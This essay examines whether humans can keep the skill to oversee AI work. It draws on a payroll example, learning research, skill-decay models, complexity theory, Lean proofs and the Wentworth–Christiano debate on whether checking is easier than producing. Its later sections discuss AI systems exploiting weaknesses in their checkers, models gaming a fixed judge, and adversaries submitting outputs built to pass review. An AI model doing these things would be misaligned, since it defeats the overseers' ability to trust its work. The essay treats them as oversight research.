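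Anyone who learns the rule for overtime pay can work out a payslip by hand, so an AI system's record at payroll could be good evidence of its reliability. Suppose that the system has made 400 changes to payroll programs over two years, and that its maker reports no failures. Before relying on this record, an engineer should ask who checked the changes. If a failure means a change that somebody later reversed, a change that wrongly left a bonus out of the overtime calculation would not count as one if reviewers approved it and employees never noticed. The record would then show how often reviewers accepted the system's work, and those reviewers may have known no more than the engineer does.

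An audit would be better, but it has to include the right cases. If 2% of payslips include a promised bonus, an auditor who recalculates ten random payslips has about an 82% chance of seeing no bonus. Someone who knows overtime law would pick out payslips with bonuses, without needing to write programs. The audit also covers only the version of the system that did the work, so after an update the engineer needs some reason to think the old record still applies.

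## The view that judgment is learned and kept up by doing the work

In Book VIII of the *Politics*, Aristotle trusts outsiders to judge music less than he trusted outsiders' judgment in Book III. He argues that people who do not perform can hardly be good judges of those who do. He therefore wants children to learn to sing and play while they are young. They may stop playing as adults but will still judge music well because of what they learned.

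So a judge must have done the work at some point, but need not still be able to do it. A little earlier, Aristotle raises the awkward case of the Spartans, who could tell good music from bad without ever having learned music.

Many people who hold this view today also claim that judgment fades once practice stops. Bainbridge argued this about plant operators, but Aristotle denies it. If people need practice only to acquire judgment, employers need to worry only about new recruits, and an engineer who wrote payroll code for ten years can safely spend the next twenty reviewing an AI system's code. If people also need practice to keep their judgment, hers could fade during those twenty years.

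It is also unclear which work a judge needs to have done. Turekian, Gabel and Martin (2026), in *Contextual Judgement in the Age of AI*, describe a student who uses AI to evaluate a vaccination strategy. The analysis is clear and well reasoned, but it overlooks unreliable refrigeration, intermittent electricity and low public trust, so the strategy would almost certainly fail. They argue that AI makes the judgment needed to catch such omissions more valuable, and may also be undermining the system that used to produce it. But people may learn to ask about refrigeration through work other than writing vaccination plans. A nurse who has thrown away spoiled vaccine after a power cut would ask at once, even if she had never written a plan. In payroll, the equivalent experience might be answering complaints from underpaid staff.

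### Where the loss would fall

*Can You Judge without Doing?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, proposes a way to determine which kinds of judgment depend on doing the work. It begins by noting that people worry that students who never write code will be unable to judge an AI system's code, yet don't expect film critics to be able to work a camera or wine critics to be able to make the wines they score.

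The paper first sorts cases by whether the finished product shows everything that matters about its quality. In what it calls Regime 1, it does. The overtime calculation mostly falls under Regime 1, because anyone who knows the law can in principle tell from the code whether it pays people correctly. In Regime 2, quality also depends on how the product was made, which the product doesn't reveal. Suppose the AI system has also tidied up five years of time records, some of which had no clock-out time. The new table looks complete, but its quality depends on whether the system looked up the missing times or guessed them, and nobody can tell that from the table.

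A judge may be able to get the information she needs second-hand, from books, teachers or colleagues, or she may be able to get it only by producing such work herself. Either can be true in each of the two regimes, so there are four cases. The payroll examples below are illustrations and do not come from the working paper.

| | A judge can learn this second-hand | A judge may learn this only by producing |
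|---|---|---|
| The product shows its own quality | Promised bonuses count towards the regular rate | Which tidy-looking code will be hard to change next year |
| Quality also depends on a hidden process | Guessed clock-out times make time records unreliable | Which shortcuts are tempting when cleaning thousands of records |

People who stop producing lose access to the knowledge in the right-hand column but keep the rest. The working paper therefore predicts that the decline in judgment will be concentrated in some kinds of work. An employer who accepted this would worry less about whether reviewers know the bonus rule than about whether they can still recognise code that will cause trouble later.

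The proposed remedies differ too. For Regime 1, the paper suggests training through simulation. A trainee might review 200 payroll changes with planted faults and find out after each one what she had missed. For Regime 2, it suggests documenting the process. In the example, this would mean logging every time record the AI system changed and how it chose the new value. Where neither is feasible, the paper suggests that people produce a modest amount of work themselves to calibrate their judgment. An engineer might write one overtime calculation every quarter and compare it with the AI system's version.

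It is hard to tell which knowledge requires doing the work and which can be learned by talking to people who do it. Harry Collins asked Barry Barish a question about power recycling that might have seemed like one only a builder of detectors would think to ask, but Collins learned to ask it by talking to people during his years among gravitational-wave physicists.

But the people Collins learned from were building detectors, and some of what he knew went out of date when the field moved on without him. Second-hand knowledge has to come from somebody who has it first-hand. One reviewer can manage without producing anything, but if a whole profession did the same, its members would have nobody to ask about new kinds of faults. They could ask the AI system that now did the work, but then they would be learning how to judge from the system they were supposed to be judging.

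### Bounded and unbounded checks

In *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), Bob Osano, a mathematician at the University of Cape Town, works out what this view would mean for teaching. He argues that having AI take over routine calculation so that students can concentrate on judgment, as optimists hope, is safe only for some kinds of checking.

A bounded check is a quick way to test an answer without reconstructing it. One of his examples uses eigenvectors. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only multiplies by a number, called the eigenvalue. Take the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and suppose an AI system gives (1, −1) as an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3. Multiplying the matrix by the vector gives (2 − 1, 1 − 2) = (1, −1), the same vector, so its eigenvalue is 1, not 3. A correct answer for eigenvalue 3 is (1, 1), which the matrix turns into (3, 3).

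Osano says when he introduces bounded checks that a student who could not have produced the result can still confirm it, but he later writes that a student who could not construct the eigenvectors cannot run this check. His first claim is correct, because running the check requires knowing what an eigenvector is and how to multiply a matrix by a vector, while finding the eigenvectors also requires solving a quadratic equation and then a set of linear equations for each solution.

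With an unbounded check, there is nothing to substitute the answer back into. Osano's example is a lake where people want to know how many fish they can catch each year without destroying the stock. A simple model is

dP/dt = rP(1 − P/K) − H,

where P is the stock, r its growth rate, K the largest stock the lake can support and H the yearly catch. Without fishing, the stock grows fastest when it is half of K, and it then grows by rK/4 a year. A larger catch than that would exceed growth at every size of stock, so the fish would die out. Asked for the sustainable catch, an AI system may well give rK/4.

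Suppose that K is 10,000 tonnes and r is 0.4 a year. The answer is then 1,000 tonnes, and the arithmetic is right. But that catch brings the stock down to 5,000 tonnes, where one bad year would push it lower. Fishing would then exceed growth, and the stock would collapse. It would also collapse if the lake could support only 9,000 tonnes, because the largest sustainable catch would then be 900. If K is 10,000 and people catch 900 tonnes, the stock settles at about 6,600 and can recover from any drop that leaves it above about 3,400.

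Osano thinks a defensible answer is a range below the maximum, with its assumptions stated. The single figure is wrong because it omits a safety margin. He says only a student who has done the underlying analysis can see this, which seems too strong. A fisheries officer who has never solved a differential equation could ask what happens in a bad year, though she would need someone else to work out the answer.

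He argues that an unbounded check generally takes about as much competence as the work itself, and often more, because avoiding a plausible error is easier than spotting one. The tasks that need such checks are also the ones for which people most want AI. The payroll change involves both a bounded check, running the program on the Labor Department's example, and an unbounded one, deciding whether the examples cover every kind of pay the company gives.

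### Construct before you delegate

Osano draws two principles from this. "Construct before you delegate" means that students should learn the concepts and procedures needed to understand and check a class of work before they routinely hand it to AI. They don't have to master every component by hand before using AI at all. "Let verification set the ceiling" means that a student may delegate only what she can check independently. This limit depends on the student and the task, so she might delegate finding the eigenvectors but not choosing the fishery model.

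Osano sketches an example sequence for a course. Students first work without AI, then write their own explanations and have AI criticise them. Next they propose a strategy before discussing it with AI. They then have to find faults in AI output, and only those who can do so go on to delegate that kind of work. Osano doesn't think teachers can detect or prevent AI use at home. He would move the unaided work into class, on paper and for few or no marks, so that students gain little by cheating.

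The two principles can conflict. Suppose a student learns entirely by reading and discussing other people's solutions, and then finds every planted fault. She has passed the test that sets the ceiling, so it would be odd to forbid her to delegate because she had solved few problems alone. For her, "construct before you delegate" would be a mistaken prediction about how people learn to check work. An employer could also test reviewers on planted faults without asking how they learned to find them. But the test would have to include unbounded checks, which are the hardest to set and mark.

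Teachers once had a similar fear, that calculators would destroy pupils' competence with numbers. Osano, citing a 2003 review by Ellington, says this did not happen. Teachers shifted their attention from hand computation to number sense. Mental arithmetic did suffer, but Osano thinks this matters little once a student understands numbers.

He argues that calculators were safe because pupils learned the basics first and because calculators could do so little. A calculator cannot formulate a model or construct a proof, so students still had to learn to do those things themselves. Generative AI, by contrast, produces plausible output at every level. A calculator is also reliable within its range, whereas an AI system can give fluent but wrong answers with no sign of where its competence ends.

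This is a reasonable explanation, but it is hard to know from one precedent which conditions mattered. The contrast in reliability is also smaller than Osano suggests, because he relies largely on work from 2023 for AI systems' mistakes, and current systems make far fewer mistakes in mathematics. The difference in scope, however, has grown. Osano himself concludes only that the calculator precedent cannot settle the matter.

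He also acknowledges that his main assumption is unproven. Mathematicians may have learned to judge by calculating only because universities taught them that way. If so, the dependency comes from how they were taught, and AI might help students reach the same understanding by another route. He calls the strictness of his approach a bet on an open question, and he has not yet tested the sequence on students.

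### Whether judging can be the practice

The research on learning that Osano cites does not quite show that people have to produce work themselves to learn. Cognitive load theory, which concerns the limits of working memory, holds that beginners learn best from guided instruction and worked examples. Research on "productive failure", led by Manu Kapur, finds that they can learn more by first attempting a problem and failing, if instruction follows. Osano points out that both approaches require effortful thinking from the learner. A worked example helps only if students explain the steps to themselves and then solve problems alone. Explaining someone else's solution to oneself is closer to judging than to producing, so judging may be at least part of the practice people need.

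*AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) goes further, arguing that the learning happens when a student checks an answer against what she already believes and reasons about why it holds. A trainee who evaluated an AI system's payroll code this way would not miss out on that learning. But she may never evaluate it that deeply, because fluent output makes a narrow check feel sufficient. A reader who can follow every step feels as though she could have taken it herself, and a completed check looks the same whether or not she could.

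If this is right, people who don't produce the work themselves mostly lose a reason to think hard. An engineer who writes the overtime calculation has to decide, rightly or wrongly, what goes into the regular rate, but a reviewer can approve the code without considering the question. Perhaps a reviewer could get the same benefit by listing what the calculation must include before she opens the code. That would take minutes, but people might well skip it under deadline pressure.

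### How quickly judgment would fade

An employer who accepts that practice matters still needs to know how much of it people can lose, and how soon the damage would show. Gan models this with a simple equation for evaluative skill:

next skill = (1 − decay) × current skill + gain from practice.

In Gan's model, a person loses a fixed share of her skill each period and regains some by producing outputs herself. Suppose an engineer with a skill level of 100 loses 10% of her skill each year and gains 10 points through practice, so she stays at 100. If an AI system then starts producing half of her outputs, she gains only 5 points a year. Her skill falls to 95 after one year and 90.5 after two, and it keeps falling towards 50, where she would lose 5 points a year and gain 5.

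The table applies the same invented numbers to her and to two trainees who start from zero.

| Years | Experienced engineer, practice halved | Trainee, full practice | Trainee, half practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 41 | 20 |
| 10 | 67 | 65 | 33 |
| 20 | 56 | 88 | 44 |

After ten years, the experienced engineer is still about as skilled as the trainee who practised fully, and twice as skilled as the trainee who did not. A company that looked only at its experienced reviewers would underestimate the problem for a long time.

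These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If skill didn't decay, as Aristotle believed about music, the experienced engineer would stay at 100 even if she never wrote another line. The calculation also assumes that half the practice gives half the gain. If the first few tasks each year teach most of what there is to learn, her gain might fall only to 9, and her skill would settle at 90. The INSEAD paper's suggestion to do a modest amount of production for calibration makes most sense if practice works like that. Gan's equation also leaves out any skill gained from reviewing. If a year of careful reviewing added 3 points to the 5 she still gets from writing code, she would settle at 80 instead of 50.

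Gan adds a second equation for the number of senior evaluators. Each year some leave, and juniors hired a fixed number of years earlier replace them. If firms hire fewer juniors, the number of seniors doesn't change until the first smaller cohort is due to join them. In an illustrative scenario where juniors take ten years to become seniors and the hiring shortfall began in 2022, the number of seniors starts to fall around 2032. With 3.3% of seniors leaving each year, half of the eventual decline would take about another two decades.

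Fewer recruits eventually mean fewer seniors on almost any theory, so a fall in the number of seniors would not show that practice produces judgment. To support that claim, researchers would have to find that each senior had also become a worse judge. Gan calls the prediction untested, because the data end before any affected cohort has become senior.

Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) is more confident. It argues that today's productivity gains come mainly from experts who developed their judgment before AI existed, and that firms are hiring fewer juniors because AI now does the routine work that used to train them. The evidence on hiring is mixed. Gan cites payroll data in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers after late 2022. But Gan also cites Lambert and Schindler, who found that the apparent effect of AI on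 hiring shrank sharply once they accounted for remote work. Gan's own test found no sign that young workers in production-heavy jobs had become less likely to be employed, though the survey could not detect people who had never been hired into those occupations.

Even where firms keep hiring, juniors may have little reason to practise. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that learners who take time to master material risk falling behind peers who focus on producing more with AI. A manager who compares trainees by their output will reward those who are learning less.

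### The paradox of supervision

The engineers and researchers whom Anthropic surveyed and interviewed might be among the first to show such effects. Their "paradox of supervision" is that relying on Claude may erode the skill needed to supervise it, which combines both halves of the modern view.

The interviews also suggest how the loss might happen. One employee explained that people who debug a hard problem by hand build a model of how the system works, partly by reading documentation and code that turn out not to matter, whereas Claude takes them straight to the problem. This incidental reading could especially help people catch errors of omission. An engineer who once came across the code for bonuses may wonder why the new overtime calculation never refers to it.

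A senior engineer at the company mainly used AI where they already knew what the answer should look like, and said they had developed that ability by doing software engineering "the hard way". They thought a junior would need to make a deliberate effort to keep learning. This is what the view predicts, but nobody in the senior engineers' generation learned to judge code by reviewing an AI system's work, so they can't say whether that approach would have worked.

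Some of their colleagues disagreed. One said that exploring ideas faster with AI had sped up their learning in some areas. Another objected that worrying about getting rusty assumes that coding will one day go back to how it was. That is a good reply to the fear of losing the ability to write code, but the paradox arises even if nobody writes code by hand again, as long as somebody still has to supervise the system that writes it. A better reply is that programmers have given up lower-level skills before. One engineer noted that most lost a deep understanding of how programs handle memory when they moved to higher-level languages. They can still judge programs, though partly because the software that now manages memory is very reliable.

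The survey cannot settle the disagreement. Answers were not anonymous, people who felt strongly about Claude may have been more likely to respond, and the company asked staff about their skills without testing whether they had become worse at finding faults. Models have also become more capable since the survey. In August 2025, when the best models available were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, more than half of the respondents said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. The share of work they can fully delegate may well be higher now.

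Some of the engineers had already started doing occasional tasks by hand to maintain their skills, even when they knew Claude could do them. This is close to what the INSEAD paper recommends. It might be enough if a little practice can maintain those skills, but the engineers were guessing at how much they needed.

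## Whether checking an output is easier than producing it

Overseers can check some of an AI system's outputs without any of the skill that went into them. The clearest examples come from computational complexity, which people often cite when arguing that humans will be able to oversee AI systems more capable than themselves. If overseers could check all outputs this way, practising the work by hand would be a waste of time.

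Suppose a manager is drawing up a Saturday rota for 100 employees, each of whom either works or has the day off. The rota must satisfy 400 rules such as "Ann works, or Ben works, or Cat has the day off", each of which requires at least one of its three parts to be true. She can check a finished rota in an hour or so by reading down the list of rules. Finding a rota that satisfies every rule could take far longer. There are 2^100 possible rotas, about 1.3 × 10^30, and a computer that tried a billion every second would need about 40 trillion years to get through them. Computer scientists, who call this problem 3-SAT, have faster methods than trying every rota, but none that is quick for every list of rules.

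P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can confirm a "yes" that quickly if it is given the right evidence. For example, "Is there a rota that satisfies all the rules?" is in NP, and the evidence is the rota itself. Every yes-or-no problem in P is also in NP, because a computer that can solve a problem quickly doesn't need evidence. The P versus NP problem is whether the two classes are the same, and nobody knows the answer. In *P vs. NP for Dummies*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson puts it informally as whether trying the possibilities one by one is sometimes essentially the best method. Most computer scientists think the classes differ, which would mean that some answers are quick to check but slow to find.

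### Two cheap checks

Factoring 8,051 by trying the prime numbers in order takes 23 divisions to get to 83, but checking that the factors are 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. The difference grows quickly with the size of the number. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude in September 2026 to factor an 896-bit number from a well-known set of challenges, a public record. The number has 270 digits, and its two factors have about 135 each. Multiplying them by hand takes about 18,000 single-digit multiplications, and a laptop can do it in far less than a thousandth of a second.

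A person can do this multiplication without knowing number theory or trusting Weis or Claude, but she has to know what counts as an answer. The number 1 and the original number also have the right product, and a careless checker would accept them.

Matrix multiplication also has a quick check, although a less obvious one. To multiply two grids of numbers, A and B, each with n rows and n columns, the school method uses n multiplications for each of the n² entries in the answer, or a billion when n = 1000. Suppose an AI system supplies an answer, C. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to test it without redoing the multiplication. The checker picks a random column of 0s and 1s, r, multiplies B by r and then A by the result, and compares this with C multiplied by r. If C is right, the two always agree. Multiplying a grid by a column takes about n² operations, so the three multiplications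 take about three million when n = 1000.

Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the AI system's answer, C, has 51 instead of 50. If the column r is (0, 1), then Br is (6, 8) and A(Br) is (22, 50). Cr is (22, 51), so C is wrong. If r is (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43), so the check misses the error. Of the four possible columns of 0s and 1s, only (0, 1) and (1, 1) reveal it.

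A wrong answer of any size fails for at least half of the possible columns. If C has an error at some position, the columns can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only in having a 0 or a 1 there. Switching the 0 to a 1 changes the mismatch between the two sides, so the sides can't agree for both columns in a pair. One check therefore misses an error at most half the time, and 20 independent checks all miss it less than once in a million. The 20 checks take about 60 million operations, compared with a billion for the school method.

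AI systems have recently changed what we know about this gap. *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), a post by computer scientist Bill Gasarch on the blog Computational Complexity, describes the results. In October OpenAI showed that the number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows only about as fast as n^2.25, far more slowly than the n³ of the school method. In November it proved that a computation using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. For this kind of computation, checking a large enough product therefore provably takes fewer operations than producing it, but the difference is much smaller than with the school method. When n is 1000, the bound is only about 2.8 million operations. Nobody has proved a similar bound for computers in general.

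### What depends on P versus NP

AI systems have also narrowed the gap for 3-SAT. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999. Under this hypothesis, the time any method takes to solve 3-SAT grows at least as fast as 2^(cn), where n is the number of variables (here, employees) and c is a fixed number above zero. If c were 0.1, every ten extra employees would double the time. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by Gasarch's co-author Lance Fortnow in Computational Complexity, explains that the exponent in the new algorithm's running time grows like n log log n/√(log n), which is slower than any fixed multiple of n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered.

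P versus NP is still open. The hypothesis is stronger than the claim that the two classes differ, so they can differ even if it is false. The new running time also still grows faster than any fixed power of n. Fortnow points out that the algorithm gives nothing new for some other famous NP problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables. It also won't help the manager with her rota. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store such a problem.

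The refutation does weaken one reason for believing in large gaps. Beame (2024), in *CSE 599I Course Notes*, called the hypothesis a reasonable conjecture because more than 50 years of effort had barely improved on trying every possible solution, but that record turned out to be misleading. Gasarch (2026), in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!*, gives two reasons for thinking that P and NP differ: many people have looked for fast algorithms and failed, and a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would give one for every problem in NP. He finds the second more convincing, and the refutation casts doubt mostly on the first. There has also been progress towards showing that P and NP differ. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes as a "warmup" to the original problem.

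But the answer matters less to an overseer than whether she has a quick way to check the output in front of her. If somebody proved that P equals NP and found a fast way to factor numbers, producing the factors would become easier, but checking them would still take one multiplication. If somebody proved that the classes differ, the payroll engineer would learn that some problems are hard to solve, which wouldn't help her decide about the overtime calculation. Problems in NP have a quick check by definition, but her problem may not be in NP.

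### Proofs that a computer checks

Checking a long mathematical proof can take experts months, even though a proof is supposed to contain everything a reader needs to confirm it. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes an alternative, the formal proof, in which every step goes down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Formal proofs have so many steps that people usually have software, such as Lean, check them. Someone who has never proved a theorem can run Lean and find out whether a formal proof is valid.

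This became important in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 45% came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post from a project that teaches mathematicians to use Lean. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code. People often overlook a wrong sign in a long manuscript, but Lean would catch it.

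As Lee (2026) explains in *(auto)formalization, but why*, Lean establishes the formal statement, relative to the axioms and assumptions used. It doesn't establish that the statement says what its author meant. Suppose an AI system supplies a payroll program and a valid formal proof that, for every employee, the overtime premium equals half the regular rate times the hours above 40. But several lines earlier, the system has defined "regular rate" as the hourly wage, which still leaves out the bonus. Lean would accept the proof, because the program does exactly what the theorem states.

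The payroll engineer could find this mistake without being able to prove anything, but she would have to read the definition and know the law. Szeider similarly read the Lean statement of the 3-SAT result and concluded that it correctly expresses the intended theorem, with a slightly weaker bound than the paper's. Reading a statement is usually much less work than reading its proof, but it still requires knowledge of the subject. A perfect proof gives little protection to someone who wouldn't notice a wrong definition of the regular rate.

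Xena warns that Lean code written by AI needs further tests before anyone relies on it, and that in many cases, including OpenAI's release, nobody has yet done them systematically. Lean itself has had a bug that affected its soundness, and AI systems sometimes exploit weaknesses in whatever checks their work. The post still argues that Lean code gives strong evidence once somebody has done the tests.

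Even a perfect check may leave the overseer without much understanding. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results verified in Lean, but that his belief is "basically an appeal to authority" until he has studied them himself. People who check a proof by hand can have the same problem. Fortnow recalls in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) that as a new graduate student he spent many hours on a difficult manuscript until he felt he had checked every step. When he presented it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition behind the proof, and he had none. He could accept the proof, but he would probably have struggled to repair it if a step had failed.

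### Claims about every case

The engineer can show that the payroll program is faulty with a single wrong payslip. To show that it has no faults, she would have to rule out an error on every possible payslip, and checking any number of correct ones may not be enough. The same is true of many of the claims that overseers most want to confirm, such as that a program has no bugs or that a website has no security holes.

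Testing a payroll program on every possible input soon becomes impractical. Suppose hours run from 0 to 80 in quarter-hour steps, and wages from $8 to $100 and bonuses from $0 to $5,000 in one-cent steps. There are about 1.5 trillion combinations, which a computer could test in 17 days at a million per second. If employees can also receive a second bonus in the same range, testing every combination would take more than 23,000 years. The tests would also require the right answer for each payslip, and the obvious way to get those answers is to write a correct payroll program.

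Programmers can avoid some of this by reasoning about the code instead of running it, but software can do only some of that reasoning for them. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato compare two kinds of tool. An analyser takes any program and produces a true statement about it, for example that the premium never exceeds $500. A verifier takes a program and a statement, and answers either "true" or "don't know". Anyone with an analyser can turn it into an equally powerful verifier by comparing its result with the statement. The reverse is also possible if there are only finitely many possible statements, because the analyser can try them all on a reasonable verifier. Cousot and his colleagues prove that no general method can turn verifiers into equally powerful analysers when there are infinitely many.

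Checking is easier than producing in this precise sense, but it can still be impossible to do completely. The paper also proves a version of Rice's theorem, a classic result about the limits of computing. Apart from trivial cases, no verifier that avoids false approvals can confirm every true statement about what programs do. It has to answer "don't know" about some correct programs.

The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from verifying a particular program. A programmer can write simple code and supply a proof with it. But somebody still has to specify what the program should do in enough detail for a computer to check, and that can take as much work as writing the program.

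### Unclear purposes

An easy check also needs a standard to check against. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gives the example of buying a fridge. He wants the one that is best by his own long-term values, but he can't write down a test that only the best fridge would pass. Even a mathematical proof that a particular fridge was best wouldn't help him, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to check the proof's assumptions.

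Complexity theory deals with exactly stated problems. Nobody has stated the problem of choosing a fridge exactly, so the theory can't be used to show that it's hard, and more computing power wouldn't help. The payroll engineer has the same difficulty if her manager also asks for payslips that employees will find clear. She can recognise some confusing payslips immediately, but she has no equivalent of the Labor Department's example.

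People and AI systems can often compare two outputs even when they can't define what makes one good. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) had small language models write several stories for the same prompt, compare them in pairs and pick the best. A stronger model judged the picks better than the models' ordinary stories more than half the time, and the advantage grew with the number of stories. The researchers call this a generation-verification gap.

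The result is useful but weaker than the name suggests. It shows that the story a model chooses is better than the average story it writes. A cook who can tell which of her five soups is best has a gap in this sense, but she may not be able to recognise a soup better than any she could make. Someone overseeing a more capable AI system needs to judge work above their own level, and this experiment did not test that.

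### What is missing

Errors of omission are a problem even when the purpose is clear. Suppose an AI system lists wages, commissions and shift premiums as the payments that count towards the regular rate. The engineer asks an infallible lawyer about each item, and the lawyer confirms all three. The lawyer would give the same answers whether or not promised bonuses belonged on the list. To find the omission, the engineer has to think of bonuses herself, and thinking of what belongs on the list is the task she gave the AI system.

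*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generalises this argument. A reviewer who can test only some of the possible items, and who has no independent guarantee of completeness, can never certify that nothing is missing. Her tests would give the same results whether or not the correct list includes an item she hasn't thought of. She may still notice an omission if the missing item occurs to her. If she knows that the law recognises four kinds of payment, she can also tell that a list of three is missing one, but she has to look elsewhere to find out which.

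They also tested how well AI models find omissions. They took 240 lists of words with a given meaning and asked models to correct three versions of each: the original, one with two wrong words added, and one with two right words removed. The table shows the results for three sizes of the same model.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Wrong words caught | Missing words restored | Needless additions to each correct list |
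|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| 14 | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| 72 | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The largest model restored more of the missing words, but mainly because it suggested many more words of every kind. An overseer who asked for a dozen extra bonus rules after every payroll change would also catch more omissions, but her colleagues would soon start ignoring her requests.

Synonyms are partly a matter of opinion, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test with exact rules, such as "contains a double letter". This time the reviewer was GPT-5.1, a stronger model, and it saw all 15 candidate words, so it only had to go through them to find what was missing. It restored 64% of the missing words but also proposed additions to 54% of complete lists, a difference within the margin of error. It did better with wrongly included words, catching 94% of them, clearly above the 64% of correct lists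 from which it proposed removing something.

These models are no longer the strongest, and the failure isn't inevitable. In a related task, GPT-5.1 was much worse at listing all the words that satisfied a rule than at judging words one at a time. The difference almost disappeared when it was allowed to reason first, probably because it could then apply the rule to each word in turn. Even the smallest model could write a short program that applied the rule almost perfectly. An engineer with a complete list of payment types could go through it in the same way, but she may not have such a list, and reasoning for longer won't necessarily supply it.

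The paper also found that models that were fairly good at judging whether a program was correct wrote tests that rejected most correct programs, usually because the tests expected the wrong results. Discarding every set of tests that rejected a program already known to be correct cut the false rejection rate from 58–92% to 5% or less, but it also eliminated most of the sets. The payroll engineer can't do this, because she wouldn't need a new program if she already had a correct one. She can apply a weaker filter by discarding any AI-written test that contradicts the department's example.

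Repeated review can make a list of outputs look better than it is. If reviewers delete wrong items but seldom add missing ones, each round leaves fewer visible mistakes and most of the same omissions. A payroll specification that five people have approved may therefore be no more complete than the first draft.

### Whether the overseer can ask again

In 2022 Wentworth argued that people draw the wrong lesson from P and NP. The problems in NP are those whose solutions are easy to check, so P ≠ NP could show at most that checking is easier than finding when checking is easy. He also gave a case where producing is easier than checking. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. The 896-bit number is a less extreme case. Its creators only had to multiply two primes, but before someone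 factored it, nobody had a practical way to confirm from the number alone that it was the product of exactly two primes.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that most people's confidence in checking comes from everyday experience, not complexity theory. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, investigators often catch a fraud with a fraction of the effort it took to commit, and people can tell that software is useful to them without being able to write it. In 2022, Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI and later joined Anthropic, also based part of his case for optimism on checking being easier than producing. He noted that comparing two smartphones is much easier than building a better one, but accepted that the principle has exceptions.

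Christiano also thought that Wentworth's example made the overseer's task too hard, because she doesn't have to judge every possible program. If she wants a program that stops and receives one she can't understand, she can send it back and ask for a clearer one. If she orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall and receives one that is only a millionth of an inch over six, she can ask for a taller pile instead of getting a better ruler. The Linux kernel's maintainers do something similar when they ask contributors to explain how their code works.

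This is a good reply to the argument from impossibility. Rice's theorem implies that there will always be some correct programs the checker can't verify, but an overseer can do without those programs if the AI system can write others that she can check. She would lose some good work this way, perhaps including the most original.

Asking again works better the more often the AI system gets the task right. Suppose the engineer's check passes every correct program and one in 20 faulty ones, and she keeps asking until a program passes. If 80% of the system's attempts are correct, only about 1% of the programs she accepts will be faulty. If 20% are correct, about 17% of those she accepts will be faulty, and if only 1% are correct, about 83% will be, even though her check hasn't changed. A capable system therefore makes a mediocre checker look very good on easy tasks, so the system's hardest tasks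 will be a better test of her checking.

The calculation also assumes that faulty programs pass by accident. Wentworth replied that checking gets much harder when an adversary is looking for outputs that will fool the check. The adversary would submit a program that looked obviously fine, rather than a suspicious borderline case that the overseer could send back.

A model can learn to satisfy a judge without improving its work, even if it has no bad intentions. Motwani and colleagues trained a model to write stories that would score well with a fixed judge and a fixed list of criteria. The scores rose almost to the maximum, but a separate evaluation showed no consistent improvement in the stories. Training with pairwise comparisons and gradually adding new criteria worked better, and human readers preferred the resulting stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. Similarly, an overseer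 who always runs the same three tests on payroll changes might get programs that pass those tests but are no better otherwise, especially if the AI system's developers use her approvals to train it.

Christiano answered that a flaw can be hard to find and still be easy to recognise. Finding a security hole in a large program may take weeks, but confirming it usually takes far less time once somebody points it out. He cited contests in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. In the entries he had read, even laypeople could see the trick fairly quickly once somebody explained it. If this is generally true, overseers could get help from other AI systems that look for flaws.

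Wentworth was not convinced by the lack of counterexamples, because people who can't recognise a flaw won't notice that they have missed one. Christiano replied that researchers can measure this by looking for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or years of training to confirm once somebody has pointed them out. In software, somebody who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking in. This seems right for security holes and bugs, but less so for a plan whose faults would show only after years or that nobody can safely try.

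Confirming individual flaws also doesn't show that none are left. An engineer could fix ten real mistakes found by an AI critic and still not know whether there was an eleventh. Christiano can reply that people delegate work all the time without such certainty, and that a good chance of catching each serious flaw is often enough. Wentworth thinks that reviewing papers seems easy partly because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything. If overlooking one error carried the death penalty, few people would feel competent to review. But Christiano pointed out that few people would dare to write papers either, so high stakes alone don't show that reviewing is harder than writing.

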